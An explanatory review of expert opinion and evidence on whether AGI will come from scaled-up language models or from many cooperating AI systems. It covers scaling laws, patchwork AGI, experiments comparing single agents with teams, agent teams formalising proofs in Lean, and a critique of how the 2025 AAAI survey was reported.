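# Expert opinion on whether AGI will come from decentralised systems or scaled-up language models

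## What the question means: scaled-up language models, decentralised systems and AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about whether, when and how it will come. Some expect it from large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, once companies have trained them with enough computing power and data. Others think it will take a new kind of model. A third group, with a much smaller literature, expects it from many AI systems working together, none of them general by itself. Most surveys, forecasting panels and interviews on the subject ask about scaling or dates, and few ask about groups of systems.

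### What counts as AGI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines AGI broadly as a hypothetical model or system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 represents AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI economically, as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of this review, which the research organisation RAND published, and its human authors checked and revised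 it.) Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, says in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* that AGI must have the full cognitive range of the human brain. The surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, instead use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

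The definition of AGI can affect which route seems more likely to lead to it. An economic test measures only the work produced, so a network of narrow specialists could pass it. A test modelled on one educated adult fits a single system more naturally, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave what they call "economy-level AI" to others. Two researchers who expect the same future systems could therefore disagree about whether those systems count as AGI.

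### Language models and what scaling does to them

An LLM is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are numbers called parameters, and the largest models have very many of them. Developers feed the network huge amounts of text and have it predict what comes next, while an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce each error. This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as a sum or a piece of code. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems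 when they can use more computing power for those steps.

Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters, with the basic method unchanged. Its appeal rests on a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured at OpenAI. They trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Where neither data nor computing power was the bottleneck, the loss followed a simple formula:

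L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant that the team fitted to the results. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which lowers it by about 5%. The exponent for computing power was smaller, about 0.050, so ten times the computing power lowered the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

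People were impressed that these cuts of 5% or 11%, though they sound small, kept coming, and that a company could estimate the gain before it paid for the training run. Models with lower loss also turned out to be better at translation, programming and many other tasks they had not been individually trained for. Developers kept scaling up, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. Sarma and colleagues set out the argument that some researchers drew from this: the laws have held over several orders of magnitude, there is no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size, and the breadth of what the models can do suggests that they are learning something general. On this view, scaling up current methods with incremental improvements would be enough to reach AGI, without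 any new idea.

The argument is weakest where it moves from predicting text to being intelligent. The formula doesn't specify a loss at which a model would become generally capable, and Sarma and colleagues concede that the relation between prediction and intelligence is unclear. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a minimum loss in the formula and treats the law as a local empirical pattern because the slope varies between experimental settings.

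The word "scaling" has also become less clear than it was in 2020. In the year or so before the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when a model is used, and less from size alone. A researcher may take "scaling" to mean only a bigger pre-training run, or may include these other methods. So "scaling LLMs will not be enough" is a weaker claim than "LLMs will not be enough", and a survey answer about one should not be treated as an answer about the other.

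### Why some researchers doubt that scale is enough

A paradigm is a basic method of building AI, such as LLMs. Other paradigms include symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, logic and representations instead of learned numerical weights, and learned world models, which are meant to represent how an environment behaves and changes. People who doubt scaling believe the LLM paradigm lacks some ability that more data and chips will not provide.

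Memory is the most concrete example. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model does not learn from its work except through notes that other software keeps for it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists continual learning among the problems that must be solved before AGI can be built. It is difficult because a network tends to overwrite old knowledge when it takes in new knowledge. In the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, mathematics rose from 4 points to 10 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and reasoning about novel problems rose from 0 to 7, while long-term memory storage stayed at 0. The scores only cover models up to 2025, and developers have since put much effort into memory, so the zero suggests that progress was slow there but does not prove a permanent limit.

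Other doubts concern how LLMs deal with the world outside text. *World Models* (2026), a survey of that line of research, lists three weaknesses of LLMs: no lasting internal picture of the state of the world, limited causal reasoning (working out what would happen if someone intervened, rather than what usually occurs together), and trouble with long plans. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) adds that people generalise from a few examples, whereas LLMs need vast amounts of data and, on one account, store many special cases where a brain would form an abstraction.

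Some of these complaints have held up less well than others, most clearly the one about long plans. In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues wrote in *Distributional AGI Safety* that most models could manage only software tasks that would take a skilled person under three hours. Within weeks, one model was estimated to manage tasks of nearly five hours, a figure Sarma and colleagues cite, and newer models have gone well beyond that.

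An expert can think today's methods are insufficient and still expect AGI soon. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* summarises an April 2026 interview in which Hassabis named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. By October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. A survey that asked him whether today's methods are sufficient could therefore give a very different impression of his views from one that asked him for a date.

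### Four meanings of "decentralised"

Here, a decentralised system is one whose general ability comes from many interacting parts, with no single model or controller responsible for the whole. Writers on AGI use the term more loosely, to mean at least four different things.

One kind of decentralised system is *many agents thinking together*. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" whose joint capacities exceed those of any one model. The added ability comes from the agents' interaction, so the agents could be identical. The idea is older than LLMs. In 1986, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, each too simple to need any thought, which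 become intelligent when joined in the right way (Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*).

A *patchwork of specialised models and tools* relies on differences between its parts. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a financial report. Agent A divides up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts the figures from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone. "Patchwork AGI" would be the same arrangement on a far larger scale, covering enough kinds of task to count as general. The example is a multi-agent system (several agents that divide, share or compete over work), but it is not strictly decentralised because Agent A acts as a controller. Their paper also allows for a version with no controller,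 in which agents find one another and borrow or buy skills.

"Decentralised" can also mean that *many firms and developers build the parts*. One company might supply an agent that reads contracts and another an agent that checks them, and common technical standards would let the two exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues describe the end point as an economy of agents and call AGI in this sense "a state of affairs". No single laboratory would have built it, so none would announce it. By contrast, a patchwork inside one company has a single owner who could switch it off.

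The last sense of "decentralised" is *training or ownership spread over an open network*. Ben Goertzel, who leads the project SingularityNET, argued for decentralised development in an interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. This sense mostly concerns who controls the technology and where the computers are, and implies little about how the AI works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes techniques that let developers train a model across several data centres, which reduces their dependence on one giant site. The resulting model can be an ordinary LLM. Conversely, one company can run thousands of cooperating agents in one building.

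A respondent who favours "decentralised AI" could mean any of these. Only the first two are directly about where general ability comes from, and they are closest to this report's question.

### Why the two options are not opposites

The choice between scaled-up language models and decentralised systems mixes two separate questions: what the parts of a system are and how many there are. The table gives one example for each combination.

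| | One system | Many systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts are LLMs** | GPT-5 answering a question by itself | The agents that share out a financial report in Tomašev and colleagues' example, if each runs on an LLM |
| **Parts are not LLMs** | The design of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, for a model that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it | Minsky's society of simple processes |

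The examples in the lower row are a proposed design and a theory of mind, so the table shows what is conceivable, and some cells are much more developed than others. Working systems made of many non-LLM parts exist, but they are narrow. In *The gathering swarm*, Gharbawi points to AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at expert level through contests among many agents. However, those agents were used mainly for training, and a single network played each match.

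The top right cell makes expert opinion hard to tally, because a large group of LLM agents is both a product of scaling and a multi-agent system. Better LLMs make better members, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the members may all be copies of one base model. Somebody who expects AGI from such a group could answer yes when asked about scaling and again when asked about multiple systems, without contradiction. Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026) also lists scaling, new paradigms, better coordination between agents and self-improving AI as separate pathways, though it is about the later step from AGI to superintelligence.

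The boundary between the columns is also unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model but ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with web access and other software. In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026) quotes Bratton and colleagues as saying that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude". If that is right, much of what people now call one AI already belongs further to the right in the columns.

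In every survey in the later sections, doubt about scaling does not imply support for decentralisation. A researcher who thinks that scaling a single LLM will fall short has rejected the top left cell without choosing any of the other three. That researcher may want LLMs with a better memory, a symbolic component, a world model, or a society of agents, or may think that AGI will never come.

### What surveys ask, and whom

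Surveys ask about AGI in two main ways. Some present a statement, such as "scaling current methods will produce AGI", and ask respondents to rate their agreement or its likelihood on a scale. Others ask for the probability that AGI will exist by a given date, or the date by which AGI will have a given chance of existing. For instance, Sarma and colleagues report that the 2023 AI Impacts survey produced a median of 2047 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but such a date doesn't show which route would lead to it.

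Readers can easily mistake the share of experts who agree with a claim for the probability that it is true. Suppose that 100 researchers each see a 40% chance that scaling will suffice. Asked whether it is likely, all 100 will probably answer "unlikely", and a headline could truthfully report that every expert doubts scaling, even though each gives it a 40% chance. Now suppose that 60 researchers put the chance at 55% and the other 40 put it at 5%. A majority answers "likely", yet the average probability is 35%, lower than in the first group. Agreement questions measure how many people hold a view but not how confident they are. Probability questions also measure confidence, but they require a precision that few people have about an event without precedent. The wording of either kind of question also affects the answers.

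A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from whom it draws its respondents, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year, or the members of a professional society. The survey cannot include anyone missing from the list, so a frame of conference authors leaves out engineers at AI companies who do not publish. The response rate is the share of invited people who take part. If 1,500 of 10,000 invited researchers take part, it is 15%.

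A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, because the 1,500 people who answered may hold much the same views as the 8,500 who did not. If the two groups' views differ, the result suffers from non-response bias. For example, people who find AGI exciting may be more willing to spend half an hour on a questionnaire about it than colleagues who consider it a distraction. Organisers can compare the two groups on facts they already have, such as seniority or country, but they have no record of what the people who did not answer believe.

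## Arguments that AGI will come from many systems, and the replies

The idea that general ability can come from many limited parts goes back at least to Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the same period, researchers in distributed AI built small working systems of cooperating programs. In the contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith described in 1980, one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the first assigns it to the most suitable bidder. Such systems divided work well, but programmers had written each part for a narrow job, and connecting the parts did not make the whole general.

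Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied the idea to advanced AI in *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). As Tomašev and colleagues summarise his argument, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep taking on new tasks. Drexler expected specialised components, but a single LLM can now translate, program and summarise. Anyone who now expects AGI from a group of systems therefore has to explain what the group adds.

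### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group of agents would have more even abilities than a single agent. Matching people across most tasks takes perception, knowledge, reasoning, several kinds of memory, an understanding of other minds and much else. In late 2025 no model convincingly had all of these, and the same model could answer a doctoral-level question and then fail an easy one. The agents that companies build on these models have different strengths and weaknesses. For example, one can search a company's files and another can run code. They also differ in their scaffolding, the software that controls what a model does and in what order. Scaffolding for legal work may make an agent better at contracts and worse at everything else, so agents can specialise even when they run on the same model.

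A group can use these differences by sending each task to the agent with the best skills or tools for it, and by splitting up tasks that no agent can do alone. The agents need a common way to find and instruct one another, which two standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, have begun to provide. As more agents connect, the group covers more kinds of task. It could become general slowly, or quickly if someone introduces a much better orchestrator (the agent or program that assigns tasks).

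Such a network could grow without anybody planning an AGI, because the most capable models cost too much for most jobs and businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and software that picks between them. Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace of this growth to depend on how cheaply companies can fit agents into their existing work. They compare agents with electricity, which raised firms' productivity only after they reorganised around it.

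The economic step is the weakest, because low prices give companies a reason to run many agents but don't imply that the network will become general before the best single model does. Developers are also trying to close the gaps in single models' abilities, and each gap they close leaves the network with less to add. Tomašev and colleagues put no probability on their scenario. They write that AGI "may initially emerge" this way and that safety researchers have neglected the possibility, which is a reason to prepare for it even if it is unlikely.

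They also propose recognising a patchwork AGI as a network that routinely solves problems none of its members could solve alone, across enough kinds of task to count as general. People could belong to the network only if they did narrow jobs while the agents set the goals. Without that limit the idea would be close to trivial, since a group that includes people can already do whatever people can do.

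### Why a varied group might beat its best member

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep scientific breakthroughs will come from groups of agents that think differently, because such groups search for solutions better than one very capable agent. Their main formal support is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004.

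In Hong and Page's model, an agent starts from a possible answer and improves it until its own method finds nothing better. Another agent then continues from there. Suppose a problem has four possible answers, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. A strong agent can turn an answer worth 1 or 2 into the best one, but gets stuck at 3. A weak agent can only turn 3 into 4. From a random starting answer, the strong agent ends with 3.75 points on average and the weak one with 2.75. Two copies of the strong agent still average 3.75, because both get stuck at 3, but the strong and weak agents together always reach 4.

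Hong and Page proved a general version of this. If the pool of agents is large enough, a randomly chosen group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals, provided that:

- all the agents agree on which of two answers is better;
- no agent can always find the best answer by itself;
- for every answer short of the best, at least one agent in the pool can improve it.

The model also lets agents pass answers to one another at no cost.

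These conditions limit how far the theorem applies to AGI. In a very large pool, the best individuals are all copies of the same top agent, so the proof mainly compares varied agents with identical ones. It doesn't cover an agent good enough to solve the whole problem alone, because the second condition excludes that case. The first condition is also hard to meet. A program can check a mathematical proof, but agents working on a theory of disease may disagree about which draft is better and throw away the right one.

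Singer and Garzino Demo also draw evidence from the history of science. For decades, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 two of them published decisive evidence that bacteria were the cause. In computer models of research communities, too, a group can settle too early on a wrong answer when everyone uses the same methods and sees everyone else's results at once. This is awkward for the patchwork hypothesis, because Tomašev and colleagues count very fast communication between agents as an advantage. If every agent immediately learns what the others think, the network could do routine work efficiently but make few discoveries.

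Whether the agents really differ therefore matters a great deal. Copies of one model tend to share its mistakes, and Singer and Garzino Demo agree that asking a model to criticise its own answer is a poor check, since the critic has the same gaps in its training data. They also exclude "mixture of experts" models, which send different pieces of text to different parts of one network, because the parts learn together and share blind spots. They describe three ways to make agents differ. The easiest is to add randomness to each agent's output. The next is to assign roles, such as an economist and a political theorist, to copies of one model. The most fundamental is to use models with different training data or designs.

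Their argument for role-playing is hard to reconcile with their argument against self-criticism. If a model's internal critic cannot detect a gap in its training data, an "economist" running on the same model probably cannot either. Using models with different training data and designs is therefore the most reliable source of variety, but also the most expensive, because each model needs its own training run.

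### Swarms, firms and superintelligence

Gharbawi, who works on financial technology at the Bank of England and was writing in a personal capacity, argues by analogy with nature. An ant colony can build and navigate without any ant directing it, because ants leave chemical trails that guide the others. Biologists use the term stigmergy for this kind of coordination through changes to a shared environment. A brain's neurons are also individually unintelligent. He responds to the worry that a network's parts might develop conflicting goals by noting that human societies manage such conflicts through norms and institutions.

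The analogies show that collective intelligence is possible, but they give little reason to expect AGI to come from separate agents. The brain supports the case for scaled-up language models equally well, since an LLM also consists of many simple connected units. Gharbawi concedes that his examples of distributed systems lack the agency that general intelligence would need.

*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses "ecosystem" in an economic sense. It replies to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one company's AI rapidly improves itself. The post argues that a leading company would still need investors, chip makers, data centres and paying customers, and that these would influence what it built and how fast. To earn enough money, the company would also need many other firms to adapt its models to particular businesses. One reader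 objected that making ChatGPT had needed only a well-funded organisation with good researchers. Even if the post is right about the economics, the AGI could be a single LLM. Its argument is about who has power over the technology, so it shouldn't count as support for AGI that consists of many systems.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) examine coordination between agents as a route to superintelligence. They start from a world that already has AGI, so the paper isn't evidence that groups of agents will produce the first one. They note that human organisations benefit from parallel work, which overcomes the limits on one person's time and attention, and from specialisation, which lets people combine different skills. They think today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from parallel work, because their specialisation is often superficial. They call it "an open research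 question" whether a group of identical LLMs can gain anything more.

They also think AI groups might be more centralised than human ones. Large organisations have layers of managers because a human chief executive cannot talk to every employee, but an AI in that position could. So even a very large group of agents might have a single controller, in which case it would not be decentralised in the sense used here.

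*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) takes a position between the two camps and makes a testable prediction. On CausalT5k, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, leading models scored at least 96% on a measure called "Safety" when the questions concerned what usually occurs together, but only 20–75% when they concerned what would have happened if something had been different. The paper predicts that no model will bring this gap within 10 points through scaling or reinforcement learning on reasoning alone, and that a model would need an outside layer that checks its work, keeps track of its commitments and governs what it does. If the prediction holds, it will count against pure scaling but not necessarily in favour of decentralised systems, because one company could build the whole layer around one model.

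These arguments come from a small and partly overlapping group of people. Both the patchwork paper and *From AGI to ASI* come from Google DeepMind and share an author, Matija Franklin. Singer and Garzino Demo complain that AI companies, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and most safety research concentrate on single models, which suggests that they see themselves as a minority. Only surveys can measure how many experts hold a position, and a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the few that covered multi-agent systems.

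### Whether a group of LLMs is just more scaling

Nearly all the agents in these proposals are LLMs, so a sceptic can argue that the capability comes from the models and that the group is only a way of using them. Singer and Garzino Demo would partly agree. They expect the members of their groups to be mostly transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, and they are optimistic about the technology's future. But they disagree with the plan to keep enlarging one model.

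The sceptic can also cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves, for example, beat programs built around expert understanding of the game. When a person assigns one agent to research, another to write code and a third to check, that division of work looks a lot like built-in human knowledge. A single model with more computing power might learn a better way to divide the work, or not need to divide it.

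Those who favour groups of agents can reply that running more agents is also a general way to use more computing power, and that the agents can work out their own division of labour. This reply is convincing only if extra computing power helps a group more than it helps a single agent, which researchers can test on today's systems.

### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the most systematic comparison of single agents and teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five ways of organising the work, on six benchmarks. Two benchmarks used only eight of the models, which left 260 combinations. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used the same tools and instructions throughout and matched the total number of steps, so a single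 agent got more rounds of work than each member of a team.

The five arrangements were:

- *single*: one agent does everything;
- *independent*: several agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them;
- *centralised*: an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results;
- *decentralised*: the agents debate as equals until they reach a consensus;
- *hybrid*: an orchestrator leads, but the agents can also talk to one another.

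The table gives average results for five of the benchmarks. The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% in finance means a rise from 34.9% of tasks to 63.1%.

| Type of task | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
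| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, which tests work such as system administration through typed commands, independent agents gained 1.7% and centralised teams lost 19.2%. Across all the benchmarks and types of team, the average effect was −0.3%, but results varied very widely, and the type of task explains many of the differences. In finance, one agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings, and neither had to wait for the other. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that every agent could already see, so it spent most of its effort on messages.

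Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on web research, office tasks and Minecraft, and somewhat worse on finance and software. A central controller therefore gave no consistent advantage, which mildly supports the view that AGI will come without one.

The overhead of coordination is harder to dismiss. Singer and Garzino Demo had argued that this overhead, which burdens human groups, would be manageable and often negligible for AI. But Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that LLMs read and write) as a single agent to match its performance. From the agents' working records, they also estimated that errors spread 17.2 times as much among independent agents as in a single agent, and 4.4 times as much in teams with an orchestrator. Measured by tasks failed, however, errors rose by a factor of only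 about 1.1 to 1.3, and the spread of errors did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other factors.

The most important finding for AGI is that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If this continues with stronger models, teams will help with a kind of task only until single models become good at it. But the 45% threshold has exceptions. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% on the finance tasks when working alone, and centralised teams still raised this to 79%. The researchers' full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of such cases. There will also always be harder tasks that the best single model mostly fails, and a team may still help with those.

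Better models also scored higher in every arrangement, as one would expect from Sutton's argument, but a badly chosen arrangement could cancel the improvement. The teams had at most four agents, and the main comparison varied how the agents were organised, not how much they differed in training data or design. The results therefore cannot settle the case for the varied groups that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend or the large networks that Tomašev and colleagues imagine. The experiment also used only models from 2025 or earlier.

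*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) is a newer, preregistered test of agents that have to deal with a user who can also act, a situation earlier comparisons left out. It concludes that for this kind of work "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design".

### What teams of agents proved in 2026

By then, much larger teams of agents had done things that nobody had managed before. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but people had expected it to take years to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of agents, all running on one general-purpose research model, finished it in 11 days and proved 29,500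 intermediate theorems on the way.

Some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team adopted Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, built with two collaborators. Prove2Me keeps a map of the theorems the proof needs and how they depend on each other. An agent looks at the map, chooses something to prove and adds the result for the others to find and use. Somewhat like Gharbawi's ants, the agents coordinated largely by changing a shared record. According to a timeline that Anthropic published, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

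Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger project, a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and roughly 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days and produced a version with about 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, show the plan they gave the agents at the start. They also report a problem in one published argument, which their proof avoids by another route.

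Axiom's agents had more freedom in another project, a computer-checked version of a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry. One of the company's researchers told Mehta that the staff imposed a loose hierarchy but the agents found tasks for themselves (*Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*).

Both sides can cite these results. Supporters of groups can argue that organisation made the difference in the Fermat project, since the agents failed without a shared map and succeeded with one. Supporters of scaling can point out that every agent ran on the same very capable LLM, and that four-agent teams of weaker models had struggled to make a wall in Minecraft. The projects were also centralised in that a single company owned each team and set its goal. Both teams also had an existing human proof to follow.

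Much of the benefit may have been speed. The Fermat agents wrote about six billion tokens, which would take a single agent almost two years at 100 tokens a second. Dozens of agents would therefore finish sooner even if working together didn't make them more capable. This is the parallel work that Genewein and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require specialisation. To find out whether the group added anything else, researchers would have to give one agent the same model, shared map and number of tokens, and let it run for as long as it needed.

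Mathematics also suits teams unusually well. Lean accepts or rejects each step, so the agents could not disagree about which proofs were valid, and an invalid proof could not spread through the project. This in effect gave them the shared standard for good answers that Hong and Page's theorem assumes. Most intellectual work has no such checker. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that a patchwork AGI would have to solve problems in many fields that none of its members could solve alone, and these teams worked only in mathematics.

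## The AAAI survey of 2025: scaling, symbolic methods and multi-agent systems

AAAI is a scholarly society whose members work in many branches of AI, including machine learning, logic and robotics. Francesca Rossi of IBM, its president from 2022 to 2025, invited 24 experienced researchers to join a panel on the future of AI research. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics, including reasoning, agents and AGI. AAAI's staff also surveyed the society's wider community on these topics and received 475 responses. The panel's report, AAAI (2025), came out in March 2025, and each chapter includes a short summary of the survey answers.

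Journalists paid most attention to the question about scaling. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing systems would produce AGI. Other questions covered symbolic AI and multi-agent systems, so the survey touched on most of the positions in this debate. But AAAI reported on each topic separately, and its results don't show how many respondents expected AGI to come from one model and how many from a group of models.

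### Who took part

Most respondents worked mainly in academia (67%) or corporate research (19%). About 20% were students. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. Rossi's introduction to the results doesn't give the survey's dates, its response rate or how AAAI invited people. It is also unclear who was eligible. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the survey as one of AAAI's members, but Rossi's phrase, "the entire AAAI community", could include people who only attend its conferences. By contrast, AI Impacts gave the number of invitations (19,874) and the response rate (10%) for its latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

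Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% (about 262 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 147) answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). AAAI does not give a figure for agents, but it prints most of the results to two decimal places, and these suggest that 167 people answered. For example, 68.86% is 115 out of 167, and 54.49% is 91 out of 167. Almost all the other percentages on agents also match whole numbers of people out of 167. The exception, 42.33%, matches 69 out of 163, so a few people probably skipped that question.

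It is harder to establish how many people answered the AGI questions. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* treats the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, which would mean that everyone answered them. If about as many people answered them as answered the questions on reasoning or embodied AI, the 76% is a share of between 150 and 260 people.

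| Subject | Result | People who answered | About AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up current AI approaches | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI | Unknown | Yes |
| Neural networks alone | 84% thought them insufficient for AGI | Unknown | Yes |
| Symbolic methods | 61.8% thought they must make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning | About 262 | No |
| Multi-agent LLM paradigms | 51.5% thought them essential for sustainable AI | About 167 | No |
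| Multi-agent LLM paradigms | 42.33% disagreed that they add unnecessary complexity | About 163 | No |
| Multi-agent systems that use LLMs | 68.86% saw potential in collaborative problem-solving | About 167 | No |
| Multi-agent systems that use LLMs | 54.49% saw potential in distributed decision-making | About 167 | No |

### What the 76% doubted

The 76% combines people who answered "unlikely" with people who answered "very unlikely". Those who chose "unlikely" when a stronger answer was available presumably saw some real chance that scaling would work. The other 24% did not necessarily believe in scaling, because some of them may have been unsure. The question as reported also had no deadline.

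Respondents may not have had the same idea of AGI either. Live Science defines it as the point at which machines learn as well as people or better, while Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, defines it as general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. Rossi was wary of the term, telling Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI."

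The question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which is broader than LLMs. It could include image and video models, programs that learn games by trial and error, and hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI. But Live Science wrote that 76% doubted that scaling LLMs would lead to AGI, and The Decoder's headline also refers to language models, although its article does not.

This change is fairly harmless logically, because if scaling all of today's approaches is unlikely to be enough, scaling only one of them cannot be more likely to succeed. Respondents would probably have expressed at least as much doubt if asked about LLMs alone. The change matters more for what readers conclude about the alternatives. A team of LLM agents is arguably a current approach too, so some of the 76% may have doubted that as well. But someone who reads that experts have given up on LLMs may assume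 that they prefer another existing technology, such as a network of agents.

Other press reports went further. Landymore called scaling a "dead end", but a method that is insufficient by itself can still be a necessary part of whatever succeeds. Ticong (2025) wrongly reported in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* that 76% of researchers dismissed AGI as unrealistic. The question was about one way of reaching AGI, not whether anyone could reach it.

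The remaining answers on AGI were about what respondents wanted, not what they thought would work. The Decoder reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and that 82% wanted any AGI built by a private company to be under public control. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, while 23% chose the pursuit of AGI. According to Live Science, 79% thought that perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality.

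### Why panel members doubted scaling

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the panel, gave Live Science a technical reason for doubt. He said that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers and never loops back. A short program with a loop can add numbers of any length, but a circuit without loops needs more parts as the numbers get longer. Russell argued that circuits therefore have to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, and end up working like a glorified lookup table that needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps. He pointed out that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman programs at the board game Go.

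This argument applies best to a model that answers immediately. When an LLM writes out intermediate steps, it feeds its own output back through the network many times, which gives it something like a loop. OpenAI was already selling such models when the survey results came out. These models may still have the gaps that Russell described, but the limits of a single pass through the network aren't enough to show that they do.

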